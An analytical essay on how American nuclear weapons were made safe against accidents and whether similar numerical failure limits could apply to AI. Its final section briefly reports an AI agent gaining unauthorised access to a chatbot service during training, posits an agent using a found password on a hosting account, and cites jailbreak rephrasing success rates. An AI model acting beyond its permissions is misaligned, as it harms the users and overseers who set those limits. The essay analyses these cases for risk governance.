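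A sensor's usefulness also depends on the weapon. Firing an artillery shell subjects it to forces unlike those in most accidents, so a sensor can recognise them fairly well. A cruise missile dropped from an aircraft accelerates much more gently, so its launch is harder to recognise. A demolition charge may encounter no conditions in use that it does not also encounter in storage, so its safety has to depend on signals from people.

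Sandia kept using sensors. In Donnell's notional weapon, one strong link needs an "intent" signal and the other a "trajectory" signal. The crew supplies the intent signal directly. The trajectory signal comes from other equipment, which generates or releases the pattern in response to flight conditions after the crew launches or releases the weapon. Spray and Cooper see an advantage in intent signals because these don't depend on the environment. A trajectory signal also has to come from somewhere beyond the crew's controls, which makes it harder to keep the pattern out of the system. Requiring both signals is still better than requiring a trajectory signal alone, since an accidental drop supplies no intent signal.

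### Inoperability and the weak link

Barriers and strong links eventually fail if a fire is hot enough. Weaver notes that even the most exotic alloys may weaken or melt in burning jet fuel or rocket propellant. Tougher strong links would still fail in a severe enough fire, so designers make sure that the weapon becomes unable to detonate before the strong links fail.

A weak link keeps a weapon safe by breaking early. A common weak link is the capacitor that stores electrical energy for the detonators. Designers build it from materials with a relatively low melting point, and when these melt, the capacitor can no longer hold a charge. Wolfgang compares a weak link to the small tube in a fire sprinkler, which has to give way in the heat long before the steel head does.

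This works only if the weapon cannot detonate without the weak link. If another part could supply the energy, the weapon could still detonate after the capacitor failed. The failure must also be irreversible. A capacitor that failed at high temperature and recovered as it cooled would leave a working weapon, possibly with strong links that the fire had ruined. The 1972 working paper adds that engineers must identify the characteristics that make the part fail and control them during manufacture.

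Donnell's notional example has a capacitor that fails at 300°F (about 150°C) and a strong link that fails at 1,100°F (about 590°C). Below 300°F, the strong link protects a weapon that still works. Between the two temperatures, the strong link still holds, but the weapon no longer works because the capacitor has failed. Above 1,100°F, the strong link fails too, but it is no longer needed. If the strong link failed first, the result would be a loss of assured safety, meaning that a detonation would be possible but not certain.

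The 800°F difference does not guarantee that the capacitor will fail first, because a fire may heat one side of a weapon much more than the other. If the strong link faces the flames and the capacitor is well shielded, the strong link may fail first despite its higher limit. *Approaches for Achieving Nuclear Weapon Electrical System Safety in Abnormal Environments* therefore considers the position of the links as important as the links themselves, and recommends placing them together. Engineers have to calculate each part's temperature over time to find out which fails first.

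Sandia did not always manage this with the first strong links. Plummer and Greenwood admit that the capacitor was sometimes so far away that a local hot spot could defeat the strong link before the capacitor failed. A later design largely avoided the problem by moving a small explosive pellet out of line between the detonator and the main explosive. The pellet has to be in position for the weapon to fire, so it served as part of the strong link as well as being the weak link.

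Weak links also create a conflict with the "always" requirement. A weak link must survive everything the weapon is likely to meet in normal use, so designers cannot just choose the material that melts most easily. Ideally, it would fail just above the most severe normal conditions. In practice, suitable materials are limited and manufactured parts vary, so it fails at a higher level and the strong link has to hold out longer.

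A weak link that responds to heat also does nothing in an accident without a fire. Weaver says ENDS weapons typically have at least a thermal weak link, and that designers are encouraged to add others that fail when something strikes or crushes the weapon.

### Independence

A weapon normally has two strong links in series, so energy must pass through both. The 1972 working paper estimated that a single strong link would fail to isolate the weapon between 1 time in 1,000 and 1 time in 10,000, and concluded that at least two were needed to reduce the probability of failure to one in a million. Multiplying the links' failure probabilities is valid only if they fail independently, so designers try to give them different causes of failure.

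The two strong links use different mechanisms and different patterns. If they shared a pattern, an accident that produced it once could open both. Brewer suggests other measures, such as using separate design teams, different materials or different types of energy, and placing the subsystems apart. Independent reviewers then look for causes of failure that the designs still share.

Designers can keep each strong link close to its own weak link and separate one pair from the other. This follows both the advice to place subsystems apart and the advice to place strong and weak links together. Plummer and Greenwood say this is desirable but not always possible, because the weapon has too little room and not every kind of weak link is acceptable. When two strong links share one capacitor as their weak link, they are less independent than you would expect from their different mechanisms.

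Brewer also recommends that, within a single strong link, the parts that make it work be independent of the parts that make it safe. A gear or spring can then break without affecting the shutter that blocks the energy, leaving the weapon unreliable but safe. This reduces the conflict between "always" and "never", since a designer can improve the gear without changing the shutter.

Adding more devices does not necessarily make a weapon safer. The 1972 paper warned that the devices may interact with one another, or be so complicated that they withstand accidents less well. Somebody may also leave a strong link armed by mistake after a test, and then its resistance to fire doesn't matter.

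### Three notional cases

Wolfgang illustrates the arrangement with an imaginary warhead. A signal from outside must pass an ordinary safety switch and then two strong links, which he draws as a combination lock and a padlock. Beyond them is a weak link, drawn as an ice-cream bar, which must be intact and the right shape for the weapon to fire.

| Case | Ordinary switch | Strong links | Weak link | Claimed limit on detonation |
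|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal handling | Works | Both work | Intact | 1 in a billion per lifetime |
| Power line | Bypassed | Both work | Intact | 1 in a million per accident |
| Power line and fire | Bypassed | Both eventually fail | Fails first | 1 in a million per accident |

In normal handling, the failure rates of three subsystems, the ordinary switch and the two strong links, multiply to one in a billion. The weak link doesn't contribute to this figure, because it has to stay intact for the weapon to remain reliable.

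In the second case, a transport accident brings down a power line, which touches the warhead. Wolfgang assumes that the accident has damaged and bypassed the ordinary switch. There is no fire, so the weak link survives and the weapon could still detonate if enough energy of the right kind reached the firing circuits. Only the strong links and the barrier keep that energy out. The power line supplies plenty of electricity but not the unique signals that operate the strong links, and the chance that both strong links fail is one in a million.

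In the third case, fuel from the vehicle also catches fire. The strong links hold at first, as before, but as they heat up, nobody can still claim 1 in 1,000 for each of them. Wolfgang describes their protection at that point as "unknown but lesser". By then the ice-cream bar should have melted, leaving the weapon unable to work even though the power line is connected to it.

Wolfgang gives one in a million for this case too, but he does not show how he gets it. Once both strong links have failed, only a single weak link is left to keep the risk that low. If it outlasted the strong links in 1 fire out of 1,000, the same failure rate as the other subsystems, the risk could be up to 1,000 times higher than he claims. The actual risk might be lower, since a ruined strong link does not always let energy through. But relying on that would mean assuming that melted hardware fails safely, an assumption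 Sandia's engineers had rejected.

Two separate pairs of links would give a better safety argument than a shared weak link. Suppose each strong link has its own weak link nearby, and the strong link fails first in at most 1 in 1,000 fires. Either weak link disables the weapon when it fails, so a detonation is possible only if the strong link fails first in both pairs. If the pairs are independent, that happens in at most 1 in a million fires. Weapons with a shared weak link need other evidence that it will fail in time.

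Even the figure of 1 in 1,000 is partly a matter of judgement, and Brewer writes openly that Sandia "asserts" it.

### Passive safety

Sandia's engineers prefer passive safety features. Brewer explains this by comparing an air bag, which is active because something has to trigger it in a crash, with a physical barrier, which is passive because it is already in place. A strong link in its resting state is also passive, because the gap is there before the accident begins.

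Brewer describes even the weak link as passive, though it protects people only by breaking. That seems reasonable, because the fire that threatens the strong link also melts the weak link, so the weak link needs no sensor to detect the fire, no computer or person to decide what to do, and no power supply.

Brewer allows active safety features but ranks them below passive ones, and he ranks inherent safety above both. By that standard, the old removable capsule was better than anything in ENDS.

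An alternative device that detected accidents and disabled the weapon would have to distinguish an accident from intended use, which the sensors at Goldsboro could not do. It would also need power in a wrecked aircraft, and if it operated by mistake in storage, it would leave a dud. For the crew's controls, Spray and Cooper similarly advise against relying on electronics or software to detect and block an accidental unique signal, because the same accident may disable the detector.

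## How well has the approach worked in the nuclear stockpile?

Sandia's engineers worked out the principles of ENDS by 1972. The first weapon built to them, a version of the B61 bomb, entered the stockpile in 1977, according to the House Armed Services Committee's panel. Robert Peurifoy, who directed weapon development at Sandia at the time, gave the year as 1976. By 1990, 22 years after Walske issued his limits, only 52% of American nuclear weapons had ENDS, and the panel said the rest did not meet the safety criteria.

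### Peurifoy's campaign

Peurifoy worked at Sandia for 39 years, and Nuclear Watch New Mexico, a campaign group, calls him the driving force behind many safety improvements. When he became director of weapon development in September 1973, he read all the known accident reports, which he said "scared the hell out of me". He had not seen many of them before, because secrecy rules had kept them from the weapons' designers.

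Peurifoy required ENDS in every new design and urged his superiors to have older weapons modified or withdrawn. New designs caused little trouble. By his account, the Air Force supported new safety devices as long as they required no changes to its aircraft, no extra work for crews and no Air Force money. The first condition was a problem because a strong link needs equipment in the aircraft to send its unique signal. According to Eric Schlosser's *Command and Control* (2013), a history of nuclear weapon accidents, Peurifoy once got round it by quietly having a unique-signal generator added to new cockpit control boxes that Sandia was building to operate coded locks.

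Peurifoy could also veto new weapons. Before a weapon goes to the armed services, someone has to certify it as satisfactory in a document that Brewer calls the major assembly release. Schlosser writes that Peurifoy refused to sign Sandia's release for any new bomb or warhead that lacked the safety devices.

Nobody at Sandia had that power over weapons already in service. In February 1974, Peurifoy and his vice president, Glenn Fowler, asked Sandia's managers to recommend a retrofit. Stevens recalled reactions ranging from indifference to direct opposition. The opponents argued that a retrofit would suggest Sandia had made mistakes, that new weapons would eventually replace the old ones, and that the money was better spent on research. Later that year, Fowler sent the recommendations to Washington in a letter. Don Cotter, a former Sandia engineer who had become a senior official there, replied,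 "It's our stockpile. We think it's safe."

Starting in 1975, the engineer Stan Spray gave briefings at which he showed visitors the charred circuit boards from Sandia's fire tests. Stevens estimated that about 2,200 people, roughly 800 of them from outside Sandia, had attended some 245 briefings by mid-1985. By 1990, total attendance had reached about 5,000. Spray found most audiences receptive, but the briefings led to changes in almost none of the older weapons.

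### Why the retrofits took so long

Some of the resistance was reasonable, because officers who remembered earlier failures had grounds to doubt new safety devices. In the 1960s, a safety device that the Livermore laboratory had fitted to the W47 submarine warhead caused so many problems that there was almost no confidence the warhead would work. Livermore spent four years trying to fix it, and the Navy had to replace all the warheads. Some early coded locks had batteries that ran down without warning, which left crews unable to unlock their weapons.

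The managers who expected new weapons to replace the old ones were partly right too. Most of the types on Fowler's list had left service by the late 1980s. But waiting for replacements did not make the old weapons safer in the meantime, and some stayed in service for a long time.

Cost is harder to judge. Weaver calls the measures needed for a retrofit drastic and expensive, while Drell's panel describes ENDS as relatively simple and inexpensive. Both may be right, since including a strong link in a new design is much cheaper than reopening thousands of finished weapons. Peurifoy estimated that a retrofit would cost about $100,000 per weapon. A government estimate for retrofitting the two most widely used Air Force bombs was $360 million, which would cover 3,600 bombs at Peurifoy's price. That is less than 4% of the $10 billion or more that the Air Force was planning in 1979 to spend on equipping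 its B-52s with cruise missiles.

The Pentagon agreed that year to schedule some retrofits, provided they did not interfere with buying new weapons. Work on one of the two bombs, the Mark 28, began in 1984 and stopped a year later when the money ran out. A presidential task group under William Clark reviewed the weapons programme in 1985 and found it "distressing" that the government had known of technical remedies in 1973 but had not begun modifying weapons until 1984.

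The delay mattered most for the SRAM-A, a short-range missile that bombers carried while on alert on the ground. Fowler's 1974 letter had listed its warhead. Drell's panel feared that a fire during an engine-start drill, or another aircraft crashing into a loaded bomber, could scatter plutonium or even cause a nuclear detonation. In September 1980, a B-52 carrying 12 nuclear weapons caught fire at Grand Forks, North Dakota, and the wind happened to blow the flames away from the weapons. The director of Livermore later told a closed Senate hearing that the result could have been worse than Chernobyl if the wind had blown the other way. Bombers kept carrying the missile on alert for almost ten years after the fire.

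A 1988 review for the Department of Energy, led by the former White House adviser Gordon Moe, concluded that "attention to safety has waned". Moe briefed Pentagon officials but could not persuade them to act. In 1989, Senator John Glenn happened to visit Sandia, and Peurifoy gave him a half-hour briefing. Glenn told the Secretary of Energy, James Watkins, who raised the matter with the Secretary of Defense, Dick Cheney, but this led only to another study. In May 1990 the *Washington Post* reported on the problem, and on 8 June Cheney announced that the missiles would come off the alert bombers.

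Stevens credited this outcome to commitment, perseverance, knowledge of how the system worked, luck and a leak to the press. The standard had very little force, since applying it depended on a senator's travel plans. Walske's limits guided the design of new weapons, but nobody who wanted them applied to existing weapons had the authority to insist on it.

Drell's panel found similar weaknesses in the committees that reviewed each weapon system. The service that used the weapon always chaired them, and most members usually reported to that service, so an officer who objected might damage his career. A one-star admiral chaired a newer safety committee, which Moe's review had recommended, although its members included two-star officers. The Department of Energy post responsible for nuclear weapons had been vacant or held by an acting official for more than three years. The panel wanted the Department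 of Energy to chair the top-level weapons council whenever it discussed safety, and wanted independent reviewers to be able to take unresolved disputes to the secretaries of both departments.

The government could act quickly when it chose to, and the panel praised the rapid modification of some nuclear artillery shells after a serious safety concern arose. But Sandia generally had the most influence before it handed a weapon over and very little afterwards. Applying a new safety standard to AI systems already in use would present the same difficulty, although no one in this history drew that comparison.

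### The stockpile since 1990

The end of the Cold War solved much of the problem, because the United States retired many of its older weapons. Weaver writes that ENDS spread mainly as new types replaced old ones, one at a time. The Department of Defense states in its 2020 handbook that all American warheads now meet the safety criteria in both normal and abnormal environments. It adds that not every type has every available safety feature, because designers have to weigh these features against performance.

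Insensitive high explosive, for example, is much harder to set off by fire or impact than the conventional kind, so a crash is less likely to scatter plutonium. But it is heavier and bulkier for the same energy. In 1983, the government chose conventional explosive for the W88 warhead on the Navy's Trident II missile. According to Drell's panel, using the safer explosive would have meant modestly reducing each warhead's yield, cutting the missile's range by perhaps 10%, or carrying seven warheads instead of eight. The W88 warheads sit around a rocket motor whose fuel can detonate, and the panel wanted more data before anyone judged whether this arrangement met modern safety standards.

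Engineers have since improved the links in programmes to extend the lives of existing weapons. Weaver says that the B61-12 bomb was to receive new strong links and weak links, but that more substantial safety proposals were dropped because of their cost and the time they would take. He also describes a loss of knowledge at the laboratories, which designed no new weapons between the early 1990s and the mid-2000s. When work began again, engineers had to track down the reasons for their predecessors' choices.

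Peurifoy himself later criticised ambitious life-extension programmes. According to Nuclear Watch New Mexico, he objected that they wasted money and moved the stockpile further from the designs that the laboratories had tested. This is consistent with his earlier campaign, because the older weapons had a known defect that justified the risk of changing them. Once a weapon has ENDS, another modification has to add enough safety to outweigh the risk of introducing a new fault.

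### Who checks the designers

The review process Brewer describes begins with a "safety theme", a short statement of what the designers will isolate, what they will make inoperable and which signals they will make incompatible with accidents. They turn the theme into requirements for individual components and record these in a safety specification.

Engineers look for hazards from the inside out, starting with the simplest arrangement of parts that could be dangerous and listing every source of energy or information that could set it off. Then they add the next part and repeat until they have covered the whole weapon. This also helps with accidents and factory work, because a broken or half-assembled weapon may resemble one of the intermediate stages more than the finished product.

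A separate department then challenges the result. Sandia set it up in 1968, after the accidents at Palomares and Thule, with its own funding and managers, and it reports directly to Sandia's executives. Its assessors review the design at several stages, then continue their reviews through production, the annual assessment of the stockpile and dismantlement. Brewer warns them that designers may treat a weapon as "my baby", and advises them to be tactful, stay calm and never question anybody's intentions.

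Brewer's slides carry the department's name, so his account of its independence is an insider's, and the assessors still work for the laboratory whose designs they assess. But this arrangement succeeded when Spray's group, which also reported to senior management instead of to the designers, discovered how dangerous burnt circuit boards could be. Spray thought designers listened more carefully because the group was independent. The group's findings changed Sandia's new designs within a few years but could not change the weapons already in service, because independent assessors may have no power to correct the problems they find.

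The assessors also cannot confirm the numerical limits by testing. Brewer calculates that even 50% confidence in the 1-in-1,000 figure for one subsystem would require about 700 tests without a failure, and the result would apply to only one set of conditions.

### What the clean record proves

No American nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident, and supporters of the existing weapons have often cited this. The 32 recorded accidents are too few to establish much. If every accident had carried the same risk, the chance of getting through all 32 without a detonation would have been as follows:

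| Risk of detonation per accident | Chance of 32 accidents without one |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 3% |
| 1 in 100 | 72% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 97% |
| 1 in a million | 99.997% |

The record is good evidence against a risk of 1 in 10, but it barely distinguishes a risk of 1 in 100 from one of 1 in a million, which is 10,000 times smaller. Someone who initially thought these two equally likely should now favour 1 in a million by odds of only about 1.4 to 1.

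Counting individual weapons does not help much in estimating the risk of detonation. Schlosser reports that 23 weapons had been directly exposed to fire by the time Stevens began his work, and none had detonated. Even if all 23 had been in equally severe fires, this would support an upper limit no lower than about 12% on the risk per exposure.

The accident record is even less informative about ENDS. As far as the public record shows, none of the 32 accidents involved a weapon with ENDS, so they provide no direct evidence of how well its strong links and weak links work in a real crash. Thirty-one of them had happened by the end of 1968, years before the first ENDS weapon entered service. The last was in 1980 at Damascus, Arkansas, where a repairman dropped a socket from a wrench into a missile silo. The socket punctured a fuel tank, and hours later the missile exploded, killing one airman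 and throwing its nine-megaton warhead out of the silo. Recovery teams found the warhead intact, but its design was from the early 1960s, which predated ENDS.

The sharp fall in accidents after 1968 isn't evidence for ENDS either, because strong links do not stop aircraft from crashing, and accidents became rare while nearly all weapons still had the old switches. The end of the airborne alert explains the fall much better. Dangerous conditions have still occurred since. In 2008, a maintenance crew at a missile silo in Wyoming discovered that an unnoticed fire had burned through cables leading to the missile five days earlier. Weaver reports that the warhead was undamaged.

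Some warheads that had never detonated by accident turned out to be more dangerous than their designers believed. In the late 1980s, faster computers allowed the laboratories to simulate accidental detonations in three dimensions instead of two. Drell's panel wrote that the new simulations showed the risk of unintended nuclear detonation was greater than previously estimated for some warheads. The panel concluded that in any dispute the burden should be on proving a system safe, and that a lack of evidence of danger was not enough.

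The accident record is compatible with a risk of one in a million per accident but cannot establish it, so the case for ENDS has to rest on physical arguments and component tests.

### Can safeguards cause accidents?

Even a well-designed safeguard has to operate within an organisation, and some sociologists doubt that organisations can manage dangerous technology reliably. Charles Perrow, in *Normal Accidents* (1984), argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. In an interactively complex system, parts can affect one another in ways that operators do not expect or understand. In a tightly coupled system, one failure leads quickly to the next, with little time or slack to intervene. Adding safety devices may make such a system more complex and create new ways for it to fail.

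Scott Sagan tested this theory on the American nuclear forces in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He compared it with the more optimistic views of researchers such as Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, who had studied "high-reliability" organisations. On aircraft carriers and in air traffic control, they had found people doing hazardous work with remarkably few accidents. They attributed this to overlapping checks, constant training, leaders who put safety first, and a willingness to let people on the spot make decisions. Sagan expected the nuclear forces to be a favourable case for the optimists, because they had money, discipline and every reason to avoid an accident. He found many more close calls than the public record had suggested, and safeguards had helped cause several of them.

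During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, apparently a bear, and raised the sabotage alarm. The alarm also sounded at other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, somebody had wired it incorrectly, so it rang the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

The Thule accident illustrates the problem even better. The bomber had been circling near the base as a backup for the warning system. If contact with the base was lost, the crew could report whether the early-warning radar there was still standing. If one of the plane's bombs had detonated near the base, the radar would probably have gone silent just as sensors detected a nuclear explosion, and commanders could have mistaken the accident for the start of a Soviet attack.

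La Porte replied in *A Strawman Speaks Up* (1994) that Sagan had exaggerated the optimists' position. He wrote that his group had described how some organisations achieve very good safety records, and had not claimed that they could prevent every accident. The correction is fair, but it makes the theory less reassuring for weapons, where a single failure could kill hundreds of thousands of people. Peurifoy's experience fits Sagan's account better than the optimists'. Military leaders did not put safety first when it competed with new weapons, and designers could not learn from accidents they were not told about. Schlosser reports that in the mid-1970s the armed services stopped informing Peurifoy of accidents.

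Passive hardware is less vulnerable to Sagan's objection than alarms and backup aircraft are. A strong link at rest sends no messages or orders, so it has few ways to start an accident. Sandia's engineers also try to limit complexity. Brewer calls for the most concise arrangement of safety features that will work, with as few assumptions as possible about the accident. When a passive safety device fails, it usually leaves the weapon unable to fire, as the W47's did. This seriously violates the "always" requirement but does not cause a nuclear explosion.

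Passive safety features can still affect how people behave. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Sagan warned that people may respond to an extra safeguard by taking more risks. The airborne alert may be an example, since officials' confidence in the switches of the late 1950s probably made it easier to keep armed bombers in the air day and night. ENDS could encourage similar confidence. It also can't prevent a launch that the president orders because of a false warning of attack.

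## Can a general-purpose AI system be given numerical always and never targets?

The Walske criteria specify an event that must not happen, a unit of exposure and a limit. A numerical "never" target for an AI system would need the same three parts. Researchers who propose such targets usually borrow from aviation and nuclear power. Nuclear weapons are also a useful comparison, because their designers worked to limits that nobody could verify by testing.

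### What would count as a failure?

A nuclear yield is easy to detect and almost always harmful in itself. With AI, the events that are easiest to detect are often far removed from the harm. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, a paper about the most capable general-purpose systems, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) say a limit could apply either to harm, such as deaths or economic damage, or to an earlier step, such as somebody acquiring a biological weapon. They expect the probability of the earlier step to be easier to estimate, but think it is even harder to decide what probability of that step to accept.

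If the forbidden event is "serious help with a biological weapon", deciding whether help is serious depends on what the person could have done without the AI system. Koessler and colleagues point out that nobody has settled what "without" means. It could mean without any AI, without the company's own earlier models, or without its competitors' models. If a rival's model already gives the same help, a new model adds nothing compared with competitors' models, however useful an attacker finds it. Koessler and colleagues worry that each company could then behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

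The help may also be spread over many conversations that each look harmless, and a vaccine researcher may ask the same questions as a terrorist. A developer could avoid these judgements by writing a list of, say, 500 dangerous questions and counting any complete answer as a failure, so that testers would agree on when a failure had happened. But the list would omit any dangerous question its writers had not thought of, and answers to the vaccine researcher would count as failures. Walske's limits are also incomplete, since they do not cover scattered plutonium.

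"Unauthorised action on an outside system" is easier to define, at least in a laboratory. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says it believes it should train its most capable models without live internet access, and that it has teams of its strongest models try to break out of their isolation. Under those rules, any contact with the live internet is a failure, whether or not it does damage. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek trade-news article, describes an incident in which an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) gained access to a public chatbot service during a training task, which is a clear breach even if nobody was hurt.

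The definition is less clear in ordinary use. Suppose a user asks an agent to repair a website, and the agent logs in to the hosting account with a password it finds in an old file. Whether the agent had permission depends on what the user meant, which no log records. The developer could require explicit permission for every outside account, but this would make the agent less convenient to use.

The nuclear precedent also fits one of these events better than the other. Walske's limits cover accidents but not deliberate unauthorised acts. An agent breaking into a system while doing an innocent task is much like an accident. But someone who wants help with a biological weapon is acting deliberately and can keep trying until something works. An average failure rate across ordinary users is a poor guide to that person's chances.

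*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites evidence that leading language models switched between refusing and complying 5 to 20% of the time when testers made minor changes to the form of harmful requests. If every rewording independently had a 5% chance of success, someone who tried 14 times would succeed more often than not. This is only a rough illustration, because real attempts are not independent, but it shows why a limit for deliberate misuse has to allow for repeated attempts.

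### Failures per what?

Suppose that a service has 1.2 billion weekly users, an illustrative figure, and that each holds one conversation a week. The expected number of failures is the number of conversations multiplied by the probability of failure in each:

| Probability of failure per conversation | Expected failures per week | Expected failures per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1,200 | 62,400 |
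| 1 in a billion | 1.2 | 62 |
| 1 in 62 billion | 0.02 | 1 |
| 1 in 6.2 trillion | 0.0002 | 0.01 |

A limit of one in a million is strict for a nuclear weapon in a crash, but it would be far too loose for any serious harm from an AI conversation. A regulator could instead start from an acceptable total number of failures, as Walske did. If society accepts $T$ failures a year and people hold $N$ conversations a year, the limit per conversation is $T/N$. Accepting one failure a year gives a limit of about 1 in 62 billion if each user holds one conversation a week. Many people hold more, so the true limit would have to be stricter.

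AI developers have a large advantage over Sandia's engineers in the number of trials they can run. Sandia could never have run the three million failure-free trials needed to support a failure rate of one in a million, but this imaginary service holds three million conversations in about 25 minutes. Supporting a rate of 1 in 62 billion would take three years of its conversations, and the developer would probably have replaced the model by then.

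However, a conversation counts as a clean trial only if someone would have noticed a failure. Nobody overlooks a nuclear explosion, but dangerous help with biology may look like an ordinary lesson. If the developer's monitoring misses most such failures, millions of apparently clean conversations are very little evidence that they are rare. Recognising failures is therefore a bigger problem for AI than finding enough trials.

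The choice of unit can also change how safe a system appears. Many industries use safety integrity levels, which are graded targets for how rarely a safety function may fail. Lohn (2020), in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, explains that the general industrial standard has a scale of failures per hour for functions in continuous use and a scale of failures per use for functions needed only occasionally. The best image classifiers of the time made mistakes more than once in 100 uses, which put them in the lowest level on the per-use scale. A classifier that examined ten images a second would have needed 99.999997% accuracy to fail only once in 1,000 hours, the weakest target in aviation. His figures describe the classifiers of 2020, but the conversion works for any heavily used system.

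Conversations are easy to count but vary too much to be a good unit for agents. One conversation may be two messages long, while in another an agent works for a day and takes thousands of actions. A limit per task or per hour makes more sense for agents, and a regulator could set a stricter limit for running a server than for drafting a letter.

For a biological weapon, the more natural unit is a deployment, meaning the release of a particular model to particular users with particular safeguards, because a group might need months of conversations with the model to succeed, and one success would be a disaster. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a 12-month period would fit the business cycle, but note that developing a biological weapon may take several years, so the harm could fall outside that period. Nobody can measure a failure rate per deployment, because each deployment happens only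 once.

A limit per model lifetime would resemble the limit per weapon lifetime, except that 10,000 weapons are separate objects, while all of a model's users share the same model. A trick that defeats the model's safeguards for one user will probably work for anyone else who learns it.

The risks allowed per deployment also add up across companies. Koessler and colleagues give the example of a company that accepts a 0.01% increase in the risk that a malicious actor will acquire a biological weapon. If 12 companies each released one such model a year, the combined increase would be about 1 in 830 a year. Walske had the same problem when he multiplied the risk per weapon by the number of weapons.

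### Proposed limits

Koessler and colleagues distinguish three kinds of threshold. A risk threshold limits the probability and severity of harm. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer must add safeguards, and a compute threshold is an amount of computation used in training. Risk is the quantity that matters, but it is the hardest of the three to estimate. Computation is the easiest to measure but the weakest indicator of harm.

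They recommend that companies set risk thresholds and use them to work out capability thresholds, but base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. A company would trace the paths from a capability to a harm and estimate the capability level at which the risk would exceed the limit. The risk threshold would inform the decision but not settle it, at least until risk estimates improve.

Other industries offer no obvious number to copy. American aviation rules allow a failure that prevents safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators treat a member of the public's risk of death as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues report accepted probabilities from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year, a 100,000-fold range.

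Safety integrity levels, which specify how reliable a safeguard must be, could provide a common scale. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) suggests that the levels AI companies already use are a potential analogue. The resemblance is limited because the companies' levels mostly describe how capable a model is. The strictest safety integrity level on the per-use scale allows a safety function to fail between once in 10,000 and once in 100,000 uses. Walske's limit per accident is at least ten times stricter.

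Software engineers usually show that they meet a level by using more rigorous development methods for higher levels, rather than by counting failures, according to *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026). The paper warns that these methods have major limitations when applied to AI. Sandia's engineers also relied more on how they built a weapon than on test statistics, but they could base their case on physical properties such as melting points.

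Levy and Perl propose that a public authority set an acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs to which it applies. A separate statistical test would then check whether the system complies. The test makes many slightly altered copies of an input and records the system's highest confidence in a wrong answer for each. It then fits a normal curve to these values to estimate how often the confidence would exceed a danger threshold.

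Separating the choice of limit from the test is sensible and resembles the division between Walske and Sandia. But the fitted curve can support estimates of very small probabilities only if rare cases follow the same pattern as common ones. Sandia's engineers had to make a similar assumption about unusually weak parts. Levy and Perl admit that the values do not always follow a normal curve, with language models as their example.

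To extend the result from single inputs to a whole category, the method averages over $n$ randomly chosen inputs and uses a standard inequality to bound the error $t$. For 95% confidence,

$$n = \frac{\ln 40}{2t^2}.$$

Limiting the error to at most 1% takes about 18,000 inputs, which is practical. Limiting it to one in a million takes about 1.8 trillion. The method also doesn't cover deliberate attacks, and Levy and Perl demonstrate it on an automatic braking system, which performs a single task. It may suit modest limits on accidental failures in narrow tasks, but it could not be used to certify that a chatbot will almost never help a terrorist.

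### What the developers promise

The companies' own safety frameworks contain few limits of this kind. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed 12 of them against 65 criteria drawn partly from aviation and nuclear power. None stated an acceptable probability for a given severity of harm or set a measurable limit for a released model's safeguards, such as requiring that fewer than 1% of attempts to bypass them succeed.

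Some companies do define the harm. xAI's framework refers to more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. OpenAI's refers to death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An attack that killed 500 people, injured few others and did $5 billion of damage would count under xAI's definition but not under OpenAI's. Neither definition includes a limit on the probability of such harm.

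Most of the thresholds concern capability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, reports that Astra reached the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The threshold describes what the model can do but sets no limit on how often it may do so against anyone's wishes.

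In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) object that capability thresholds often neglect outside factors, such as who wants to attack and how well society can defend itself. They also criticise companies for measuring a new model's risk against a changing baseline, such as their own previous model or a competitor's. If ten successive models each raised the risk by 10% over the one before, each step might look small, but the last model's risk would be about 2.6 times the starting level.

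Capability thresholds have still had practical effects. OpenAI required stronger safeguards for Astra because the model had reached the threshold, and later held back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. The Walske criteria did have numbers, yet many older weapons went unmodified for over 20 years, which suggests that a number is of little use unless someone has to act on it.

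The weakness of OpenAI's threshold is that OpenAI writes it, judges whether a model has reached it and can revise it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was rewriting its framework after Astra had come close to the critical threshold. The revision may well make the rules stricter, but outsiders will find it hard to tell unless OpenAI states what level of risk it accepts.

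### Who should set the limit?

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that AI companies should not be the ones to decide how much risk the public bears. They rely mainly on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found probabilistic risk analysis. Starr thought that in a democracy, technical experts should estimate risks and society should decide which ones to accept. Khlaaf and Myers West say that AI companies now both estimate the risks and decide which to accept, and cite a supposed arms race with China to justify lowering the standard.

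Khlaaf and Myers West also accuse the companies of changing what "safety" means. In established practice, engineers first set an acceptable level of risk, then make a safety case, a structured argument that the system meets that level for a specific use in a defined environment. Khlaaf and Myers West complain that Google DeepMind's framework instead uses a safety case to produce the target. They add that promises to avoid "catastrophe", or to stop models "autonomously" undermining safeguards, mean little until somebody defines those words and attaches a number.

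Their criticism of the missing limits is convincing, and Stelling and colleagues later documented the same gap in more detail. The claim that the companies accept more risk than established industries is harder to prove, because the companies haven't stated limits that could be compared with those of other industries. Established limits are also not always strict. Starr's upper bound for nuclear power was about one death a year per 10,000 people, or 34,000 deaths a year in a country of 340 million, although his design target was at least a thousand times stricter.

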